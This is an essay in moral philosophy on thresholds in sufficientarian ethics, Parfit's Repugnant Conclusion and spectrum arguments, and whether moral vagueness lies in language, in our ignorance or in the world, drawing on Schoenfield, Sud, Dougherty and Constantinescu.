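The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether some have more than others. Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If we share them equally, everyone gets four and dies, but if we give five units each to eight people, those eight live.

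In this example, biology determines what counts as enough, but it is much harder to say how much a person needs for a good life. Frankfurt thought people had enough money if they were content, or could reasonably be content, with what they had. Roger Crisp suggested in 2003 that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. Nobody could defend eighty years over seventy-nine, but this is less troubling if we only need a rough idea of when helping people stops being urgent.

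How much the exact threshold matters depends on what the theory requires. Suppose 100 units of well-being are enough, Anna has 99 and Ben has 10, and we can give either one more unit to Anna or 50 more to Ben. If a theory requires us to maximise the number of people who have enough, we should help Anna, even though Ben is far worse off and would gain 50 times as much. But if the threshold were one unit higher, neither of them could reach it, and the theory would give us no reason to choose Anna.

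The philosopher Paula Casal (2007) distinguished the claim that it is important for people to have enough from the claim that inequality above that level doesn't matter. The arbitrariness objection is more serious for the second claim. If 100 units are enough, someone with 101 can't object to billionaires having more, but if 110 are enough, perhaps she can.

Liam Shields proposed in 2012 that our reasons to help people change, but don't disappear, once they have enough. For example, an extra unit might count fully for people with fewer than 100 units and half as much for everyone else. Moving the line from 100 to 101 would then change the weight of at most one unit per person, from half to full. Floris and Timmer similarly propose making less depend on the threshold for moral status.

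We could avoid a threshold by adopting Derek Parfit's priority view, which says that benefits always matter more the worse off people are. But we would then need to say how much more. If a benefit to Ben, who is worse off, counts twice as much as the same benefit to Anna, someone can ask why it doesn't count three times as much.

### Trading quality for numbers

Parfit also made famous an argument that seems to show that small losses in quality of life can add up to a terrible outcome. Imagine ten billion people whose quality of life is 100 on some scale. A hundred billion people at 99 would seem better, because there would be ten times as many people, each only slightly worse off. A trillion people at 98 would seem better still. After 99 such steps, we reach a vast population at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than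 the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Philosophers call reasoning of this kind a spectrum argument. It looks like a sorites argument, but its form is different:

| | Sorites argument | Spectrum argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at each step | The same word still applies | The next option is better |
| What changes | Often one thing, such as the number of grains | Two things, such as quality of life and number of people |
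| What joins the steps | Modus ponens | Transitivity: if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A |

We can turn a spectrum argument into a sorites argument, so the first of these differences matters less than it seems. Parfit thought it made the usual objections to sorites arguments irrelevant. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, shows how to convert the argument for pleasures, and the same method works for populations. Call a quality of life below 100 "super" if, for any population at 100, some population at that lower quality would be better. If 99 is super, and each level just below a super level is also super (a tolerance premise), then 1 is super.

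Thomas also describes a spectrum argument that clearly depends on vagueness. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity. For any pleasure, it seems that a slightly weaker but much longer one could outdo it, since such a small drop in intensity surely can't end the ecstasy. After enough steps, a barely noticeable pleasure would outdo an ecstatic one, which is impossible because a barely noticeable pleasure isn't ecstatic at all. The argument fails because "ecstatic" is vague. So we can't conclude that vagueness is irrelevant to an argument just because it is a spectrum argument, though Thomas leaves open whether vagueness explains what is wrong with all of them, including Parfit's.

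Pummer (2022) agrees in *Sorites on What Matters* that the two kinds of argument may have a similar structure but thinks they differ in content. If we can't say whether some sand is a heap, we may only be choosing between two descriptions of the same pile. But whether one population is better than another seems to be more than a choice of description.

Pummer's other point concerns what we must accept if we reject one of the steps. Suppose no number of people at 49 would be better than ten billion people at 50. Compare three populations:

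- Z has ten billion people at 50.
- X has ten trillion people at 50.
- Y has ten trillion people at 49.

If having many more equally good lives is much better, then X is much better than Z. But Y isn't better than Z at all, even though everyone in Y is only one point worse off than everyone in X. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, because a slight difference in quality makes a radical difference in value.

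Ten trillion small losses might add up to a large one, so Pummer lowers people from 50 to 49 one at a time, adding as many new people at 49 as we like at each step. If the new lives could always make up for one person's loss, we could lower all ten billion people in Z and finish with a population entirely at 49 that is better than Z. So if no such population is better, then at some step one person's loss of a single point must outweigh any number of extra good lives.

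This argument won't persuade people who deny that extra good lives make the world better. But those who accept that premise can't avoid the difficulty by saying that it is vague which step fails. Thomas can explain why every step looks right by saying that each is at least nearly true. Pummer replies that this only makes it unclear where the hypersensitivity lies. He compares it to saying that 100 worlds are alike in every natural respect, but 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. This would be no easier to believe if it were vague which world was the exception.

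The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels avoid the conclusion of such arguments by denying that "better than" is transitive. They can accept that every step is an improvement and still say the last population is worse than the first. Thomas considers this a desperate remedy because much of our reasoning about what to choose relies on transitivity. Pummer also keeps transitivity, and thinks the ways of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion are far less plausible than most of us would like to believe.

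## Does vagueness count against objective moral truths?

Ordinary moral words such as "cruel", "generous" and "permissible" have borderline cases, just as thresholds in moral theories do. Some philosophers think this is a problem for moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist believes that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) describes a strong version called robust realism, which holds that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world and that people discover them rather than create them.

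The word "bald" is vague because people invented it and never needed to decide exactly how many hairs a person can have and still be bald. But if wrongness existed before anyone talked about it, imprecise language can't obviously explain why its boundary is vague. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* borrows an example about blood tests. Taking 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for a test would be wrong, since that is about all an adult has, while taking one millilitre would be fine. Hardly anyone believes that there is an exact millilitre at which it becomes wrong. One might conclude that there is no such thing as wrongness.

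The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 1995 that moral realists can accept vagueness. As Asgeirsson explains, Shafer-Landau thought a property could be real even if there is no fact about whether some people or acts have it. For example, some people are generous and others aren't, whatever anyone thinks of them, and for a third group there may be no fact either way. He rejected the idea that moral properties have hidden exact boundaries because moral conflict is so common that this would imply implausibly many unknowable moral truths.

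The example of mountains supports his view up to a point. Everest would be just as high if nobody had ever seen it, yet for some large hills, no fact settles whether they are mountains. So borderline cases alone don't show that a subject isn't objective. But a realist about mountains can attribute all the vagueness to the word "mountain", and it is less clear that a moral realist can do the same with "wrong".

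### Can borderline cases explain disagreement?

Shafer-Landau had argued in 1994 that vagueness could even help realists answer an old objection, which runs roughly like this:

1. If there were moral facts, people who reasoned perfectly and knew all the relevant non-moral facts would agree about them.
2. Some moral disputes would continue even among such people.
3. So there are no moral facts.

He replied that step 1 assumes that every moral question has an answer. If some have none, even perfect reasoners have nothing to agree on about those questions. Derek Parfit later made a similar suggestion, that two people arguing about whether an act is wrong may both assume that it must be either wrong or not wrong, and might stop arguing if they gave up that assumption.

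Shafer-Landau also saw a problem with this reply. Dougherty illustrates the problem with Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. Two people might briefly argue about whether Cornelius is still a kitten, but they would soon agree that he is a borderline case. Perfectly informed judges should likewise be able to end a dispute over a borderline moral question by agreeing that it is borderline.

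A realist can answer that such judges wouldn't be disagreeing, because neither would say that the act was wrong or that it wasn't. This explains why they don't converge on a verdict, but not why real people go on quarrelling. In the abortion debate, each side often thinks its own answer is clear. If the case is borderline, both sides are wrong to think so, and the realist still has to explain why so many people make that mistake. Realists have other explanations of disagreement, such as bias and disputes about non-moral facts, and they probably need them for most of the disputes that matter.

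### Is the vagueness in our language?

We can use Dougherty's example of the zygote and the cat to look for the source of moral vagueness. We may destroy a zygote to save a cat, but we may not kill a child to save one. Suppose that an embryo at some stage in between is a borderline case. It may be that our language leaves open whether we may destroy it, that there is an answer we can't find, or that the world itself is unsettled.

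Most philosophers who blame language for the vagueness of "bald" would like to say the same about "permissible". The main argument against them is this:

1. Suppose the embryo is a borderline case only because of how people use the word "permissible".
2. Then facts about how people use words could settle some doubts about whether we may destroy an embryo.
3. Facts about word use can't settle such doubts.
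4. So the vagueness isn't only in our language.

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, defends step 3 with a story. Cheryl is 150 days pregnant, and having the baby would mean missing a holiday with friends. She and her partner agonise over whether an abortion would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist then brings them data about how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, study the data overnight and work out that the word applies to this abortion on every reading that fits the data. They are relieved. Schoenfield thinks this would be a sensible way to find out whether someone is bald, but an absurd way to resolve a moral doubt.

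The neighbours' opinions might be good evidence if the neighbours were wise. But if usage fixes what "permissible" means, the folders would settle the couple's question whether or not the neighbours were wise.

Ali Abasnezhad (2023), in a reply listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, objects that the story assumes linguistic data can settle an indeterminate case. One might add that if usage leaves the abortion case open, the folders will show only that. This is a fair point about cases that are in fact borderline. But Schoenfield can use the example of a couple who don't yet know whether their case is borderline, and it would still be strange if they could learn from a survey of word use that it isn't.

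Letting usage fix what moral words mean raises a further problem. Schoenfield imagines Darryl watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Suppose our community calls it wrong to look away for 50 seconds, and another community, otherwise just like ours, calls it permissible. If each community's usage fixes what its own word means, both are right, because they mean different things by "wrong". But a realist will want to say that they disagree about what Darryl may do.

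### Could "wrong" keep its meaning when usage changes?

Realists can avoid both problems if small changes in usage don't change what moral words refer to. Dougherty illustrates one way this could work with the word "orangutan". If orangutans form a natural group, the word may refer to that group even if people sometimes apply it to other apes. Philosophers call such a group a reference magnet because it attracts words that people use imprecisely. Permissibility might also be a reference magnet.

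Schoenfield argues that this still doesn't let the realist attribute the vagueness to language alone. If a single exact property attracts the word "permissible", the word has an exact boundary and isn't vague in the way the linguistic account needs. If several exact properties attract it equally, usage may determine which one it refers to, and the anthropologist objection applies again. If nothing determines this, however consistently people speak, then even speakers of a perfect language would face borderline cases, which she takes as a sign that the world itself is vague.

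In *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, Sud (2019) accepts that moral words keep their meaning through small changes in usage, but thinks their vagueness can still come from language alone. He relies on a theory that ties a moral word's meaning to its role in practical life, such as guiding whom we blame. Two communities can give "wrong" the same role even if they apply it to slightly different acts. Sud explains that a word's reference is vague when several candidates meet the conditions for being its meaning equally well.

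He also thinks that Schoenfield's sign of a vague world is unreliable. If we invented two words, "elecuark" and "quarton", and stipulated that one means being an electron and the other means being a quark, but never said which, it would be indeterminate whether a given electron is an elecuark. Both words refer to basic properties in physics, yet nothing about electrons or quarks is unsettled; the indeterminacy arises only because we haven't finished defining the words.

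This is a good objection to the test, but Sud's own view requires a great many exact moral properties, and it is unsettled which of them "wrong" refers to. For example, one kind of wrongness might begin when an embryo is 120 days old and another when it is 121 days old. Either all of these properties are basic features of the world, or they depend on basic moral features that nobody has discovered yet. Sud grants that realists may not like either option. Dougherty notes that on any account of this kind, no exact set of permissible acts stands out with a "special ethical glow".

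Dougherty gives another reason to doubt that moral vagueness comes from language. Someone wondering whether to call a reddish-orange patch red has nothing left to wonder about once they learn that the rules for "red" don't cover it. But someone deciding whether to destroy a nineteen-week fetus still has to decide after learning that the rules for "permissible" don't cover the case.

Dougherty thinks it explains less than it seems to if we say that the act is borderline because the fetus is a borderline case of the vague word "person". The word's vagueness would carry over to "permissible" if what we may do depended on a text containing it, such as a divine command or an imaginary contract that said "Don't destroy any fetus that is a person". Robust realists don't think morality depends on how anyone worded a rule. They can still say that the fetus resembles a newborn in some important ways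 and a zygote in others, but these resemblances are facts about the fetus rather than the word.

### Is there an answer that nobody can know?

If the vagueness is only ignorance, there is an exact point at which it becomes wrong to destroy the embryo to save the cat. Critics argue against this as follows:

1. Suppose one embryo in the series is the first that we may not destroy to save the cat.
2. Nobody could ever find out which embryo it is.
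3. So there is a moral fact that nobody can know.
4. But moral facts must be able to guide what we do, and a fact that nobody can know can't do that.
5. So there is no such first embryo.

Step 4 is the disputed one. In Dougherty's example, you have promised to meet someone at seven, and keeping the promise requires you to pay up to exactly $35.41 for a taxi. Dougherty argues that if you could never know this limit, you could never decide to pay that much because of it. Constantinescu replies that people often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and that you could believe the limit was $35.41. One could add that you could still know that you should pay $5 and needn't pay $5,000.

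Constantinescu thinks a different version of step 4 is stronger. Many realists hold that moral facts give us reasons, and a reason should be able to justify an act to a perfect reasoner. He imagines Abe, a therapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family but leaves them to help a desperate patient. Suppose Abe may stay with the patient for four hours and not a nanosecond longer. If even a perfect reasoner couldn't discover this limit, it is hard to see how the limit could give Abe a reason to leave the patient.

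A realist might answer that a perfect reasoner could discover the exact limit. Constantinescu therefore imagines Mia, who wakes up with perfect moral discernment. She praises Abe if he leaves a nanosecond before the limit and scolds him if he leaves a nanosecond after it. That seems unjust, and Constantinescu thinks it also breaks a rule about how properties depend on one another. Two acts can't differ greatly in their moral properties unless they differ greatly in some other way, just as a pencil can't go from long to short by losing a nanometre.

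The realist's best reply is that Mia overreacts, because leaving slightly late is only slightly wrong. But then, as Dougherty warns, merely crossing the line between permissible and wrong can't matter as much as we usually think.

Realists must also explain why the exact moral boundary is so hard to find. On the usual account, we can't know the boundary of "bald" because it depends on countless facts about how people use the word. Schoenfield objects that if the same were true of "permissible", the anthropologist could in principle find the moral boundary by studying usage. If a reference magnet fixes the boundary instead, she says, our ignorance of it is ordinary, like our ignorance of how many stars there are, so there is no moral vagueness.

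Some realists may be happy with that result. Pruss (2022) suggests in a blog post that a robust realist who keeps standard logic should hold that moral obligation is sharp, and should not attribute our ignorance of where the boundary lies to how we use words. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that recent objections to treating moral vagueness as ignorance all fail. A realist who takes this view may or may not call the result vagueness, but must believe that some embryo really is the first.

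### Is the world itself unsettled?

Schoenfield reaches her own view by elimination:

1. Robust moral realism is true.
2. Some moral cases are borderline.
3. The source of this vagueness is our language, our ignorance or the world.
4. It isn't just our language or our ignorance.
5. So the world itself is morally vague.

If she is right, even a being who knew everything and spoke a perfect language would find no answer to whether we may destroy the borderline embryo to save the cat. She doesn't try to prove that the world can be vague. She says that readers who think it can't be may instead treat her argument as a reason to reject realism, or deny that there are borderline moral cases.

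Many philosophers used to dismiss the idea of a vague world as incoherent. Dougherty describes a version of it that Elizabeth Barnes and J. Robert G. Williams have since developed. They say that in a borderline case there are two possible states of affairs, one in which the act is permissible and one in which it isn't, and it is unsettled which obtains. This lets them keep the principle that every statement is either true or false.

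The problem isn't peculiar to morality. Sud, in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, sets out a general pattern of three claims that seem to conflict:

- It is indeterminate whether something has a certain property.
- That property is one of the most basic in the world.
- The world itself isn't vague.

The same conflict arises for consciousness as for wrongness if consciousness is a basic feature of the world and some simple animal is a borderline case of it. Few people would conclude that nobody is conscious, so it would be hasty to conclude that nothing is morally wrong.

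A realist can also deny that moral properties are basic. The American philosopher Richard Boyd thinks that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to occur together. He compares it to a biological species, whose boundaries must be vague because new species evolve gradually from old ones. Dougherty gives the example of Jasmine, an ancestor of today's orangutans who differed slightly from them. A group that includes her and a group that leaves her out may be equally natural. On Boyd's view, we should expect moral facts to be vague too.

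### A dilemma for non-naturalists

Boyd is a naturalist, which means he thinks moral properties are natural properties of the kind that science can study. Shafer-Landau is a non-naturalist. He thinks that natural facts fix the moral facts, but that moral properties can't be reduced to natural ones. Constantinescu argues that this kind of realist can't accept vagueness so easily:

1. If "permissible" is vague, the property it refers to is either vague or sharp.
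2. If the property is vague because of how people speak and think, it depends partly on us.
3. If it is vague because it covers a blurred range of more exact properties, as "blue" covers many shades, it seems to be nothing more than those properties.
4. If it is sharp, we are left with limits that nobody can know and great moral differences that rest on tiny changes.
5. So non-naturalists have to give up something central to their view.

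Step 2 looks avoidable, because speakers might decide only the borderline cases while the facts settle the clear ones. Constantinescu replies that which cases are borderline depends on the comparison. Someone may be borderline generous compared with their friends but clearly not generous compared with Peter Singer. The same trait would then depend on what speakers decide in the first comparison but not in the second.

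His case for step 3 relies on how varied moral properties are. People can be kind by giving money, giving up their time or finding a comforting word, and these acts have little in common physically. He infers that kindness looks like a mere list of different things. Asgeirsson answers that this variety comes from kindness having many dimensions, not from vagueness. Costing exactly £5 is a sharp property, yet a book, a sandwich and a bus ticket can all have it. If variety is a problem for non-naturalists, it would remain even if every moral word were precise.

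Constantinescu also considers whether the more exact properties could themselves be moral, so that courage would cover many exact forms of courage. He objects that we can pick out these forms only by calling them courage, so the general property seems more basic. This is a reason to doubt that the exact forms are basic, but it doesn't show that courage reduces to anything natural. He admits that non-naturalism may survive his dilemma, though he thinks it would have to change a good deal.

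### What must expressivists say?

Vagueness seems to be less of a problem for expressivists, who think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief about a moral property. We don't expect disapproval to start at an exact millisecond, so expressivists don't have to look for a boundary in the world. But they do have to explain what someone is doing when they judge an act to be a borderline case of wrongness.

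The attitude we take to a borderline case of wrongness can't just be weak disapproval, which is the natural attitude to something clearly but only slightly wrong, such as a small lie. An expressivist can't easily call it uncertainty either. Disapproval can be strong or weak, but this one scale can't measure both how wrong we think an act is and how sure we are. Someone may be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is very wrong.

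Constantinescu suggests that expressivists appeal to ambivalence. When considerations pull us in opposite directions, being torn can be the right response, and someone who isn't torn may have missed something. This would explain why it seems wrong to settle a borderline moral case just by laying down a definition. But people can be torn about a case that isn't borderline, for instance when duty clearly requires them to report a friend to the police. And a stranger who hears about Darryl in the park may judge that 40 seconds is a borderline case without feeling torn.

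Dougherty mentions two other options. A person might have a special attitude toward borderline cases, or it might be indeterminate which attitude they have. The second seems wrong for the calm stranger, who has clearly decided that the case is borderline.

Even with a good answer, expressivists would still face the sorites argument, since they too have to reject the premise that no millisecond in the series from zygote to child makes a difference. A 2024 paper by Jussi Suikkanen argues from assumptions about knowledge that a series like this must contain some moral facts that nobody can know. He treats this as a challenge for expressivists and other opponents of realism. If he is right, they can't avoid unknowable moral facts by rejecting realism.

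### Which everyday distinctions would change?

None of the three possible sources of vagueness threatens clear judgements, such as that we may not kill a three-year-old to save a cat. Even if the world itself is vague, only borderline cases are affected, so parents, doctors and judges could decide clear cases as they did before.

Blame near the line is more likely to change. If there is a hidden exact boundary, a parent who looks away for slightly too long seems to deserve at most a mild reproach.

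Martin Peterson proposed a larger change in *Moral Rightness Comes in Degrees* (2022; abstract on PhilArchive). He argues that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, and that we can tell this partly from how often competent speakers say so. We would then have to ask how right and how wrong such an act was, instead of whether it was right or wrong. But Peterson assumes that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. A robust realist who dismissed the anthropologist could reject Peterson's evidence for the same reason.
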